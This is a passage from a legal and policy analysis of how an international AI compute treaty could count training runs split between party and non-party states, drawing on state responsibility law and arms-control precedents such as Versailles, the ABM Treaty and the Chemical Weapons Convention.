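Other proposals would regulate large training runs instead of banning them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty with a compute threshold above which development needs rigorous oversight. Its announcement, *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out*, specifies audits of models and of information security. An auditor can examine a finished model in the directing state even if half the training happened elsewhere, and a developer that may lawfully continue has less reason to hide the foreign half. But the threshold still determines who is audited, so if only compute inside party states counts, a developer could also avoid the audit by placing enough of its compute elsewhere.

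*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, relies mainly on national regulators. They would license developers based partly on compute and could shut down their training runs, while cloud providers would have to verify their customers' identities. A regulator could refuse a licence to a developer that trains abroad, but it could not make a cloud provider in a non-party state verify its customers. Whether licensing covered the foreign part of a run would depend on how each country wrote its law.

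### Wording that would settle the point

The MIRI draft needs a few additional sentences. Article IV could include the following:

> No Party shall conduct, direct, fund or procure a training run above the Strict Threshold, wherever the machines are. Each Party shall prevent such conduct by persons in its territory, companies formed under its law, and any company they control. All computation that contributed to a model's parameters counts towards the threshold, including the computation behind any model merged into it.

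The words "direct" and "procure" would cover the rental case, and the reference to control would cover the subsidiary. The last sentence would cover merging, but it would need an exception for models that existed before the agreement, which the separate limit on post-training already covers.

This still leaves the foreign site uninspected, so Article V needs an addition:

> Each Party shall declare all covered chip clusters in its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. No Party shall use machines in another state for a run above the Monitored Threshold, or let persons or companies under its jurisdiction do so, unless that state admits inspectors on the terms of this Agreement.

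The first sentence would cover data embassies in both directions. The second would make using uninspected machines a breach in itself, so other parties would have to show only that a run above 10^22 FLOP used a site in a closed country, not how much of the computation took place there.

The second rule would considerably burden people with nothing to hide. At the rate in the example, a run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP takes about 33 chips for 35 days. A university that rented those chips from a cheap foreign provider would have to find another one or persuade the host government to admit inspectors. Setting the trigger at 10^23 FLOP would spare such users and still catch the example run, but it would let somewhat larger unmonitored runs go ahead.

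One government could also demand records that another forbids a company to release. The word "fund" could cover a pension fund that holds a few shares in a foreign laboratory, so it probably needs a requirement that the investor knew about the run. Joint ventures with equal partners would lead to disputes over who controls them.

The political problem may be larger. A state whose companies have invested heavily in foreign data centres would give up more by joining, and might stay out. Scher and colleagues' agreement depends on nearly every state joining, so a clause that drives some away could create the kind of host states it was meant to deal with. The ban on runs above the ceiling seems worth that risk, since without it a party could do abroad what it had promised not to do. The rule on uninspected machines is easier to concede, or to phase in as more states accept inspectors.

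## When does international law charge a state with a run carried out partly abroad?

General international law fills the gaps in a treaty, and for a compute agreement its most important rules concern state responsibility. The standard text is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. The articles are not a treaty, but courts regard many of them as customary law, which binds states without their signature.

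Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Whether there was a breach depends on what the treaty required, so the articles contain no rule on how many FLOP count.

Either of these two conditions, attribution and breach, can be met without the other. A government laboratory is part of the state, but its computing abroad does not breach an agreement that counts only domestic computation. If the agreement counts computation worldwide, a state may still avoid responsibility because the developer was a private company. In the example run, with 600 chips at home and 400 in a non-party state, the directing state is responsible only if both conditions are met.

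Neither condition requires damage or bad intent unless the treaty adds them. A state that trained a harmless model, or miscounted its FLOP, could therefore be in breach. It could not defend itself by saying that its own law allowed the run (Article 3). These are default rules, and the parties to a compute agreement could write different ones (Article 55).

### State laboratories, contractors and companies

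By default, a state is responsible for the actions of its government, not those of private persons. The commentary rejects charging states with everything their nationals and companies do, because private persons act on their own account. The operator rule therefore applies only if the agreement contains it.

Attribution is easy when a ministry's own laboratory carries out the run. Article 4 attributes the conduct of every state organ to the state, including the conduct of regional bodies and junior officials, even when it is commercial. The article has no territorial limit, so if the laboratory's staff operate the 400 foreign chips, that work is the state's conduct, as is the work at home. If the laboratory rents the chips, ordering them and starting the job are still acts of the state, although the technicians who keep the machines running are not its agents.

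The government can't avoid responsibility by giving the laboratory a separate legal identity on paper. Under Article 7, it is also responsible for officials who exceed their instructions. If the government told the laboratory to stay below the ceiling and the director added foreign machines anyway, international law would treat the larger run as the state's. But an employee who used a work login to train a model for a private venture would be acting privately.

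A contractor's training run is harder to attribute to a state. Article 5 covers bodies that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that guards prisoners. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as an act of the state but whose ticket sales do not. Training a model for a ministry looks more like selling tickets, even if the state owns the contractor.

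Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility attributes a person's conduct to a state if the person was "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the rule. A state's contract ordering a specific training run at specific sites is an instruction. The case is less clear if the contract orders only a model and leaves the method to the company.

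According to the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions does not usually bear the risk that its agent carries them out unlawfully. A court would ask whether the unlawful part was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it. The excess would be incidental if the ministry ordered a model that nobody could have trained within the ceiling, but would go beyond the job if the ministry ordered a small model and the company quietly added 400 chips abroad. Even then, the company's conduct is attributable to the state if the state had effective control of the work, including where the company ignored particular instructions.

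The host government might also lend a public computing centre to the project. Under Article 6, the centre's conduct would be attributed to the directing state only if the centre worked under that state's exclusive direction and exercised that state's governmental authority. Ordinary scientific cooperation does not meet this test.

### How much control is enough

A government may shape a company's work without ordering a particular run. Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have before private conduct counts as its own, and the leading cases all concern armed groups.

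The United States had financed and supported the contras, a rebel force. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held the United States responsible for its own support and planning. To hold it responsible for the contras' abuses as well, Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened. Neither heavy subsidies nor general control over a force that depended on them was enough.

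The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower threshold in *Tadić* (1999). It had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict, which depended on Yugoslavia's relationship with the Bosnian Serb forces. The appeals chamber required only "overall control", meaning that a state finances and equips a force and also helps plan and supervise its operations, but need not direct each one. The International Law Commission's commentary gives this test limited weight for state responsibility, because the tribunal was trying an individual and deciding which rules of war applied.

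In 2007, in the genocide case that Bosnia and Herzegovina brought against Serbia and Montenegro, the ICJ kept the effective control test and accepted Article 8 as customary law. It found that the Bosnian Serb forces were not under Yugoslavia's effective control during the killings at Srebrenica, and did not depend on it so completely that they were in effect one of its organs. A dissenting judge preferred the overall control test where a state and a group share the aim of committing international crimes (International Court of Justice, 2007). Exceeding a compute ceiling is not an international crime, so even the dissent's approach would offer little help in holding a state responsible for a run it directs abroad.

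Applied to a company that conducts the example run, the tests give these results:

| What the government does | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Pays most of the cost and supplies chips | No | No |
| Also joins the steering committee and reviews plans and progress | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Decides on the run and chooses the sites | Yes | Yes |

The middle row describes the most likely arrangement for a national AI project, and the tests lead to different results there. The ICJ's test is safer to rely on in a dispute between states, because the Yugoslavia tribunal developed its test for organised armed groups and a court might not extend it to a company.

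A state can also have effective control of only part of a run. If officials plan the training on the 600 home chips and let the company find extra capacity wherever it likes, the state has effective control of the home part but perhaps not of the rest. A claim that relied on attribution alone would then cover only 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the ceiling.

International law generally treats a state-owned company as separate from the state, so ownership alone is not enough to charge the state with the company's conduct. In one case, a tribunal declined to charge Iran with its state oil company's seizure of property because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure. Other decisions have charged the state with a company's conduct where the state had used its control to obtain a particular result.

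Courts may also look behind a company that is just a device for evasion. A subsidiary founded only to take the 400 chips out of the count could well be one. But courts would then only treat the subsidiary's conduct as its owner's, and if the owner is a private developer, the foreign computation is still private.

### Taking over the run afterwards

Under Article 11, private conduct counts as an act of the state if the state later "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. In 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran's leadership then announced that the occupation would continue. The ICJ held that this decision made the occupation an act of the Iranian state.

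A state does not adopt a run merely by approving of it, so a minister could praise the new model at its launch without making the run an act of the state. Buying a licence to use the model is probably not enough either. A government that nationalised the developer and continued the training at both sites would be much closer to adopting the run. An arbitral tribunal once held Greece liable for a breach of contract that began when Crete was still autonomous, partly because Greece had endorsed and continued the breach.

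Once a state adopts conduct, whether that conduct was wrongful depends on the state's own obligations, even if the company that began it had broken no rule. The adoption may also cover the conduct from its beginning. But the International Law Commission notes that a state may adopt only some of the conduct, so a government could take over the home site and disown the foreign one. That would be strange if it also kept the finished model, but possessing a model is not clearly the same as accepting responsibility for how a company trained it.

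### Why the rule on complicity fits badly

Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act. It doesn't cover a state that directs a training run hosted partly by a non-party, because the agreement doesn't bind the host and hosting the run is therefore not a wrongful act.

Article 16 also doesn't apply if the host is the helper, because it requires that the act would have been wrongful had the host done it, and it would not have been. Articles 17 and 18 don't apply either. Article 17, on directing and controlling another state, requires an act that breaches the acting state's obligations, and Article 18, on coercing one, requires an act that would breach them but for the coercion.

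The commentary on Article 16 states that "a State cannot do by another what it cannot do by itself", but it does so in a discussion of obligations that bind both states. A lawyer could argue that the principle applies more widely than the article and so answers this difficulty, though the wording of Articles 16 to 18 gives the argument little support.

These articles are exceptions to the ordinary principle that each state answers for its own conduct under its own obligations. The case against the directing state is stronger when it starts from that principle.

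### The total as a fact about the party's own act

Suppose the agreement forbids parties from conducting a training run above 10^24 FLOP, and a ministry's laboratory directs the example run, which uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The laboratory decides on the run, writes the code, starts the jobs and combines the results. All of this is the state's own conduct under Article 4, so the state has conducted a run above the ceiling.

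This reasoning treats the foreign FLOP as a fact about the run, without attributing the conduct of the host or the local technicians to the directing state. Similarly, a driver who takes a 15-tonne lorry over a bridge with a 10-tonne limit breaks the rule even if somebody in another country loaded a third of the cargo.

The International Law Commission cites two cases to show that one state's conduct can decide whether another has met its own obligations. In *Soering* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain would breach the European Convention on Human Rights by extraditing a man to the United States, where he risked inhuman treatment, even though the United States was not a party to the Convention and had not breached it. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships of mines that a third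 state had laid.

Neither case is a perfect match. *Soering* concerned an absolute ban on inhuman treatment and a man in British custody, and a court might be less willing to give a numerical limit the same reach. The decisions show that the argument is legally possible, but its success would depend on the wording of the agreement.

This argument also has a procedural advantage. The ICJ refuses to decide a claim if it would first have to rule on the lawfulness of conduct by a state that is absent from the case and has not consented. This rule could block a complicity claim, which depends on another state's wrongdoing. By contrast, this argument would require the court to find how much computation took place in the host state, but not whether the host acted unlawfully.

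Charging the directing state for its own act differs from attributing the host's conduct to it because the remedies differ, even though the state is charged with all 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP either way. If the host's conduct were attributable to the directing state, that state would have to answer for it. If the directing state is charged only for its own act, it has to stop conducting the run, which it can do by halting its jobs and sending no more updates abroad. It does not have to make the host close a data centre.

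A better objection is that the argument could catch minor helpers. If a public university lends ten chips to a run of 10^25 FLOP directed from a non-party, the run is far above the ceiling, and a careless reading would put the university's state in breach. But the agreement forbids states to "conduct" such runs, and the university only takes part in one. If the agreement instead forbade states to "participate in" such runs, the university's state would be in breach, and the drafters would have to decide whether they wanted that.

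When two laboratories make the decisions together, their conduct is harder to separate, but having a partner is not a defence. Australia once administered Nauru jointly with Britain and New Zealand, and Nauru sued Australia alone at the International Court of Justice over acts performed on behalf of all three.

The argument is weakest when the state only pays. If a government funds a foreign company that designs and runs the training, the government has no run of its own to which the foreign FLOP could be added. Other parties would then have to show under Article 8 that the state instructed the company or controlled the training, or rely on a treaty term that forbids funding.

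### When the total crosses the ceiling

A compute ceiling forbids only the total, so no single operation in a run is unlawful. Article 15 covers this kind of breach, which it calls a composite act. The breach occurs once enough acts have accumulated to be unlawful together, and it then counts as having lasted since the first of them.

At the rate in the example, the 1,000 chips together pass the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on the 24th day. On the 20th day, the directing state has not exceeded the ceiling, although it may have broken a duty to obtain prior approval. Once the run passes the ceiling, the breach dates from the first day of training.

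Article 15 may not apply. The commentary's main examples are genocide, apartheid and systematic discrimination, and it distinguishes obligations that concern an aggregate of acts from simple obligations that a state happens to breach through many acts. A court could treat a training run as one act that lasts 35 days, though the result for the example would be much the same. A national compute budget fits Article 15 better, because each run may be lawful while the yearly total is not.

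Article 15 makes a larger difference when the sites train one after the other. Suppose the laboratory finishes the home stage at 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an independent company in the host state continues the run on 400 chips. The total passes the ceiling after about six days abroad. Article 15 covers a breach "by a State" through a series of acts, but here the company, not a state, performs the act that completes the series.

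If the laboratory ordered the second stage, the state is still conducting the run when the total passes the limit, because sending the model abroad and commissioning further training are the state's own acts. But if the company downloaded published parameters and continued training by its own choice, the state finished its work below the limit, so it seems right that it should escape the charge.

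If the foreign stage instead comes first and uses 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the state's own chips cross the ceiling after about sixteen days at home, so the last act in the series is plainly the state's. This holds only if the agreement counts earlier computation on the same parameters. An agreement that forbade a party to "conduct or continue" a run above the ceiling would make this explicit.

### When a private company conducts the run

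The MIRI draft forbids parties to permit runs above the ceiling by entities within their jurisdiction. A state breaches such a clause through its own failure to act, so the company's conduct doesn't have to be attributed to the state. In the Tehran case, the militants who seized the embassy were at first private persons, but Iran was already responsible for not protecting it. The run's total compute, at home and abroad, matters here too, because it determines what the government allowed to happen.

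Duties of prevention usually require a state to make reasonable efforts, not to guarantee a result. A directing state can't inspect the host's data centre, but it can check the logs of the cluster at home, and it can require its companies to declare every site in a run and punish them for false declarations. It can also shut down the 600 chips.

Some governments will say that they did not know about the foreign part of a run. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice declined to assume that a government was responsible for arms smuggling through its territory, because limited smuggling may go on without its knowledge. A company that hid its foreign site well could give its government the same defence. Albania lost the *Corfu Channel* case because it knew, or must have known, about the mines in its waters, so the defence would be much weaker if inspectors at a registered cluster had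 already asked about regular exchanges of data with a site abroad.

The ICJ's 2007 genocide judgment offers some support for a duty that continues abroad. The court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, although the killings were not attributable to it. The duty applied wherever the state could act, and its extent depended on the state's influence over the perpetrators. A government usually has great influence over a company formed under its law. But the court limited this reasoning to the Genocide Convention, so a compute agreement would have to state a similar duty explicitly.

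### What the law of treaties adds

A directing state would probably first cite Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), under which a treaty binds each party "in respect of its entire territory" unless a different intention appears. It could argue that a compute ceiling therefore covers only computation on its territory.

That argument reads too much into the article, which prevents a party from exempting one of its provinces and was not intended by its drafters to settle how treaties apply abroad. Even if the obligation did stop at the border, the directing state's laboratory would still be giving orders and running 600 chips inside it. A court would then have to decide what "training run" means from the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose (Article 31). If an agreement says "within its borders" in one clause but not in the ceiling,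 the omission suggests that the ceiling also applies abroad.

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith. In a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the ICJ held that this means applying a treaty reasonably, so that its purpose can be realised. A state that moved 400 chips across a border solely to keep its count low would frustrate that purpose. However, the court held in 1988 that good faith does not create an obligation where none would otherwise exist. Good faith can therefore help in choosing between two possible meanings of a ceiling, but it can't add a worldwide count to an agreement that plainly limits only domestic computation.

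Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent. Counting machines in the host state imposes no obligations on that state, though the directing state might argue that it extends the agreement to a country that rejected it. The host may still keep its chips, sell time on them and refuse inspectors. Only the directing state, which accepted the ceiling, has a duty to stop.

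### Circumvention

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011) contains a rule that the 2001 articles lack. Under Article 61, a state is responsible if it takes advantage of an international organisation's competence in a field to get round its own obligation, by causing the organisation to do what the state itself may not. This applies even if the organisation did nothing wrongful. Article 17 applies a similar rule to organisations that bind or authorise their members to do what the organisation may not.

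A state can be responsible for circumventing its obligations through an international organisation even if the act is not wrongful for the organisation. Article 16, by contrast, does not apply if the host's part of the run is not wrongful for the host. If the rule on organisations also held between states, a party could not escape the ceiling by having a non-party do part of the training. But a sovereign host is not an organisation that the directing state helped to create and govern, and the International Law Commission included no such rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Circumvention also implies an intention to avoid the obligation, so the rule might not cover a run whose developer chose the host for its cheap electricity.

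The 2011 articles would apply directly if several governments founded an international laboratory to train AI models, modelled on CERN, the particle physics organisation. The laboratory would be a separate legal person and might not have joined the compute agreement. A party to the agreement that used its seat on the laboratory's governing council to bring about a run above the ceiling could be responsible under Article 61, even if the laboratory itself had broken no obligation. For a run hosted by another state, Article 61 is only an analogy. Some arms control treaties avoid relying on an analogy by expressly forbidding circumvention.

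## How have arms agreements treated a party's own activity on outside territory?

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) denied Germany an air force and forbade it to make or import tanks and poison gas. In the 1920s the German army trained pilots and tank crews and tested gas in the Soviet Union, which was not a party to the treaty. Later arms agreements contain several kinds of clause against such arrangements, and these clauses would affect a training run that uses machines abroad in very different ways.

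### German training in the Soviet Union

In April 1925 a retired German colonel signed a contract for a flying school at Lipetsk, about 500 kilometres south-east of Moscow. The school was officially a scientific institute for testing aircraft. German pilots began training there in spring 1926. A gas testing ground called Tomka opened in 1928, and a tank school called Kama, near Kazan, began training crews in 1929. War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* counts four secret bases in all, two of them for chemical weapons.

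Lipetsk trained only 120 fighter pilots and just over 300 ground staff in its whole existence, and its annual budget peaked at 4 million Reichsmarks in 1929. According to an article on the history site Brewminate, the Soviet facilities together trained fewer than a thousand Germans. But 22 future senior generals of the German air force had studied, taught or held a command at Lipetsk. The University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German Soviet alliance* summarises research by the historian Ian Johnson, who argues that Germany could rearm within six years only because of its partnership with the Soviet Union. That may be too strong, since Germany also had its own factories, engineers and war veterans. Still, the men who came back could train others, so the effect went well beyond the people trained in the Soviet Union.

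The flying school probably breached the treaty as written. Under Article 198, Germany's armed forces "must not include" any air forces, with no mention of location. The army formally discharged officers before sending them to Lipetsk and took them back afterwards, which made the link easier to deny, but the school still belonged to the army. Article 179 also forbade Germany to send military missions abroad.

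The clauses on equipment were weaker. They banned the manufacture of gas and the construction of submarines "in Germany", so they applied only to German territory. In 1922 German shipyards, with the navy's support, founded an office in the Netherlands to design submarines, which foreign yards then built. This kept the navy's designers in practice without any submarines being built in Germany.

Part of Germany's secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union became public in December 1926, when the *Manchester Guardian* reported on Soviet munitions shipments and on an aircraft factory that the German company Junkers had run near Moscow. Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former head of government, raised the matter in parliament on 16 December, and the government fell the next day. The bases survived, and according to War on the Rocks, the cooperation grew rapidly after the scandal.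 The editor's preface to Speidel's *Reichswehr und Rote Armee* (1953), a memoir by an officer who took part, describes a very limited circle of officers who knew about the work. After a German magazine hinted in 1929 that some military aircraft were outside the country, a court sentenced its editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to eighteen months in prison.

The Allies did almost nothing. Their inspectors could visit any point "in German territory", which excluded Lipetsk. They left Germany on 31 January 1927, six weeks after Scheidemann's speech, because the Allied governments kept to their earlier agreement to end the inspections. The Council of the League of Nations could still order investigations in Germany, but it never did. The German school closed in 1933 because relations between Berlin and Moscow had collapsed after Hitler came to power. Korrell (2007), in *Albatros- und Heinkel-Flugzeuge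 bei der Fliegerschule der Reichswehr in Lipezk*, dates the army's departure to 12 October.

The Allies had a clause that covered the German flying school at Lipetsk, but their inspectors could not cross the border and they did not want to reopen the matter. A compute agreement could easily end up in the same position. Germany brought home skill and drawings from Lipetsk, which border officials don't find in a search, and a developer can send a trained model home over a network. But the Soviet Union was a full partner, with its own officers and engineers at the bases, while the owner of a rented data centre need not be a partner.

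### A naval treaty with broader wording

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the size of any one battleship at 35,000 tons and the total tonnage of each fleet. These caps correspond to a per-run ceiling and a national compute budget. Article V applied the size limit to any battleship "constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a party, so the treaty did not have the gap that the submarine designers used.

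The limit would have applied to a British battleship built in a Spanish yard, because a party had ordered it, and also to a Spanish battleship built in a British yard. The same wording applied to computation would cover the ministry laboratory with 400 chips abroad, as well as a developer from a non-party that does most of its training in a party's territory.

The treaty was easier to verify than a compute agreement would be, because a battleship has to join its owner's fleet, where others can see it. Even so, several navies built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed and understated their weight, which foreign observers could only estimate.

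### Missiles on foreign soil

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. In Article IX, each side agreed "not to transfer to other States, and not to deploy outside its national territory" the systems that the treaty limited. Otherwise, either government could have placed extra interceptors in an allied country or given them to an ally. Because the treaty banned both, the two sides did not have to decide whose total an interceptor abroad would count toward.

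In an agreed statement, the two governments added that the ban on transfer covered blueprints and technical descriptions specially prepared for building such systems. A compute agreement could likewise ban the transfer of training code and partly trained parameters, which the directing state has to send abroad before the foreign chips can do any of the training.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty led to a dispute about sites that already existed. The United States had early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, and in the 1980s it began replacing them with much more capable ones. The Soviet Union objected that the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a party's own territory. The United States replied that the sites were older than the treaty and that it was only modernising them. A developer with a foreign data centre that predates a compute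 agreement could make the same argument each time it replaced the chips.

START I (1991) and New START (2010), which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also banned basing those weapons abroad. New START still allowed submarines to visit foreign ports and bombers to stay abroad temporarily. A ban on basing AI chips abroad might not cover renting 400 chips there for 35 days, which is long enough to finish the run but looks more like a port visit than a base. The ban would therefore have to apply to using chips abroad.

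Governments own all missile silos and bombers, and satellites can see them, while foreign data centres are ordinary commerce. A ban on a party's companies having data centres abroad would be easy to write but would cost far more than keeping missiles at home did.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required its only parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, to eliminate their missiles of the banned type wherever they stood, including American missiles already in Western Europe and Soviet ones in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The host countries agreed separately to admit inspectors. This is the best precedent for inspecting the foreign part of a training run, but it worked because the hosts wanted the treaty to succeed, unlike a country that sells freedom from inspection.

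### Circumvention and existing partnerships

In SALT II (1979), a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner" (Article XII). The treaty never entered into force, though both governments said they would respect its limits.

The clause was a compromise. Soviet negotiators had wanted a ban on transfers like the one in the ABM Treaty, but the United States supplied missiles to Britain and wanted to remain free to help its allies. Washington then told its allies that Article XII only spelled out a duty that every treaty party already has, and that it would not affect existing cooperation.

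The same thing would probably happen with a compute agreement. The directing state would deny that it had meant to avoid the limit, and the clause contains no test of intent. The clause seems useful as a backstop for arrangements that nobody foresaw, but a poor substitute for a counting rule.

START I and New START both barred their parties from taking on international obligations that conflicted with the treaty, but explicitly exempted "patterns of cooperation" with a third state that were already in place at signature. Britain could therefore keep drawing Trident missiles from a stock in the United States. New START, which expired in February 2026, also banned transfers to third parties, with the same exemption.

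An exemption of this kind was tolerable because it covered one well-known partnership and the size of the British force was known. AI developers have many foreign partnerships, and an agreement that exempted all of them would exempt much of the hardware it was supposed to count. If the parties had to exempt some sites, they could list them by address and fix the number of chips at each, so that developers couldn't keep expanding exempt sites.

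The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 addressed helpers more directly. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and requires parties to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" such an explosion anywhere. Applied to compute, this wording would cover a government that pays for a foreign training run without controlling it. It would also cover a public university that lends ten chips to someone else's project, so a compute agreement that borrowed the wording would need to set a minimum share below which help is exempt.

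### Nuclear activities under a state's control

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) extends inspection to some activities abroad. Article III.1 requires parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards apply to material in peaceful activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction, "or carried out under its control anywhere".

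A compute agreement that used these words would cover the 400 chips that a ministry's laboratory runs abroad. The ministry's state would have to accept inspections there, but inspectors would still need the host state's consent to enter.

Nuclear accounting also differs, because under the standard safeguards agreement, responsibility for exported uranium passes to the importing state. This suits uranium because each kilogram is in one place at a time and the danger moves with it. Applying the same approach to FLOP would bring back the territorial rule, making each state responsible only for computation done on its own territory.

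Article III.1 also exempts the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. A compute agreement could not exempt the United States and China in the same way, because they have the most compute to count.

The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol (1997) comes closer to the problem of a split run. The agency drew it up after inspectors found a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, and more than 140 states now have a protocol in force. Article 2.a.(i) requires a state to declare research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the work uses no nuclear material. The requirement applies wherever the work is carried out, if it is "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state.

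Like computation, research without nuclear material can leave very little for an inspector to measure, so the protocol requires the state to disclose the work. Funding alone triggers this duty, which avoids the dispute over effective and overall control. If a compute agreement copied the protocol's wording, a government that only paid for a foreign company's training run would still have to declare the run and its location.

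If the declaring state can't provide access to a site, the protocol sensibly requires it to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency by other means. For a training run, this could mean handing over job logs, invoices and the files that the two sites exchanged.

The reporting duty is much weaker for private work. A state has to make reasonable efforts to report certain private research, but only if the research takes place on its own territory. Under this wording, the state has nothing to declare if a company trains a model abroad with its own money and without government authorisation. Even when a run is declared, the other parties would only learn about the 400 chips, and whether the run broke the ceiling would depend on another article.

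### Keeping the activity where inspectors can go

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists the treaty's most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with few peaceful uses. Part VI of the Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, bars parties from producing, acquiring, keeping or using these chemicals "outside the territories of States Parties". A party may send them abroad only to another party, which may not pass them on to a third state.

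This ban supports a national limit. No party may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time for permitted purposes such as medical research, or acquire more than a tonne in a year. Most production must take place at a single small facility, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. Inspectors can check there that the total stays under a tonne because the party may not keep a second stock in a country they cannot visit. If production in non-parties were lawful but counted towards the tonne, inspectors would need a figure that nobody could check.

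The ban on outside activity has no minimum quantity. A laboratory at home can make less than 100 grams a year for medical research without declaring it, but making even one gram in a non-party is a breach. Other governments therefore only have to show that the activity took place, which is easier than showing how much was made.

The additional clause suggested above for the MIRI draft, which would bar parties from using uninspected foreign machines for runs above 10^22 FLOP, follows the same idea. It is more lenient because it allows the use of machines in non-party states that admit inspectors and exempts smaller runs.

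The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons' *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it, so few laboratories lose anything by having to avoid non-parties. A young compute agreement might have dozens of states outside it, some with large data centres. The chemical rule did apply from the first day, when the convention had fewer than half its present members, but it imposed little burden even then because hardly anyone has a lawful commercial reason to make a nerve agent abroad.

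### Laws that follow people abroad

The annex binds states, so each party needs national law to make individuals and companies comply. Article VII of the convention requires each party to prohibit its people and companies from doing anything the convention prohibits states from doing, and to extend its criminal law to such acts by its nationals anywhere in the world.

Many parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have been slow to extend their laws to their nationals abroad. By 31 July 2025, 132 of the 193 parties (68%) had laws that fully did this, nine had partial ones, and the other 52 had reported none, according to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). In 2013, 122 parties had full laws. Some countries lack only this measure. Bahrain has reported every other basic measure on the OPCW's list, but neither the 2012 nor the 2025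 report records this one.

At least 140 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention ban work with Schedule 1 chemicals outside parties' territories. The 2025 report lists 140 parties that fully prohibit the forbidden activities with scheduled chemicals, which requires this ban and several bans on transfers. Another eleven prohibit the activities in part. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012) has the last separate count of bans on activity in non-parties. It found 102 parties with a full ban and three with a partial one.

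The current figures rely on governments' own reports, and some governments gave the organisation less complete answers in 2025 than in earlier years. The figures also describe only the laws as written. To use such a law, a prosecutor would need evidence from a country that may not cooperate.

The duty to apply the law abroad covers only natural persons, so a party can meet it without regulating what its companies do in other countries. If a developer's foreign subsidiary ran the 400 chips, a law of this kind would apply to an engineer who was a national of the directing state, but not to the subsidiary or to a local engineer.

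### Which clause suits a training run

The table shows how the main clauses would apply to the example run, which uses 600 chips at home and 400 in a non-party state, if a compute agreement copied each clause with as few changes as possible.

| Clause copied | A ministry's laboratory runs the 400 foreign chips | A private developer rents them |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty: built by, for or within a party | Whole run counts | Whole run counts only if the work is for the state, or if "by" includes companies |
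| ABM Treaty: nothing deployed abroad | Breach, however little the chips do | Probably no breach |
| SALT II: no circumvention | Arguable, depending on why the chips are there | Harder still to argue |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty: checks on activity under the state's control anywhere | Inspections, if the host agrees | Nothing, unless the state controls the developer or "jurisdiction" covers it abroad |
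| Additional Protocol: declare research abroad | State must declare the site | Nothing to declare, unless the state funds or authorises the work |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: no activity outside parties | Breach, however little the chips do | Depends on national law |

The chemical clause looks like the best model for machines in closed countries, because it is easier to prove where a run took place than how much compute it used. It also gives states that want data-centre business a reason to join, since developers from party states could do their larger runs only on machines in party states. The naval and Additional Protocol wordings are better models for the ceiling, because together they count a run as the directing state's own whether that state performs, orders or funds it.

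All of these clauses are weak on private companies (right-hand column). Governments owned the missiles and the battleships, so drafters could mostly ignore them. Companies do most large AI training, so a compute agreement would have to name companies in its clause on outside territory.

Applied to compute, the chemical clause would need a threshold, like the one in the rule proposed for the MIRI draft, because a ban on any amount of compute would bar a party's companies from using data centres in non-party states. The threshold would bring back some of the problem of quantity, since a developer could claim that its foreign job fell below it.

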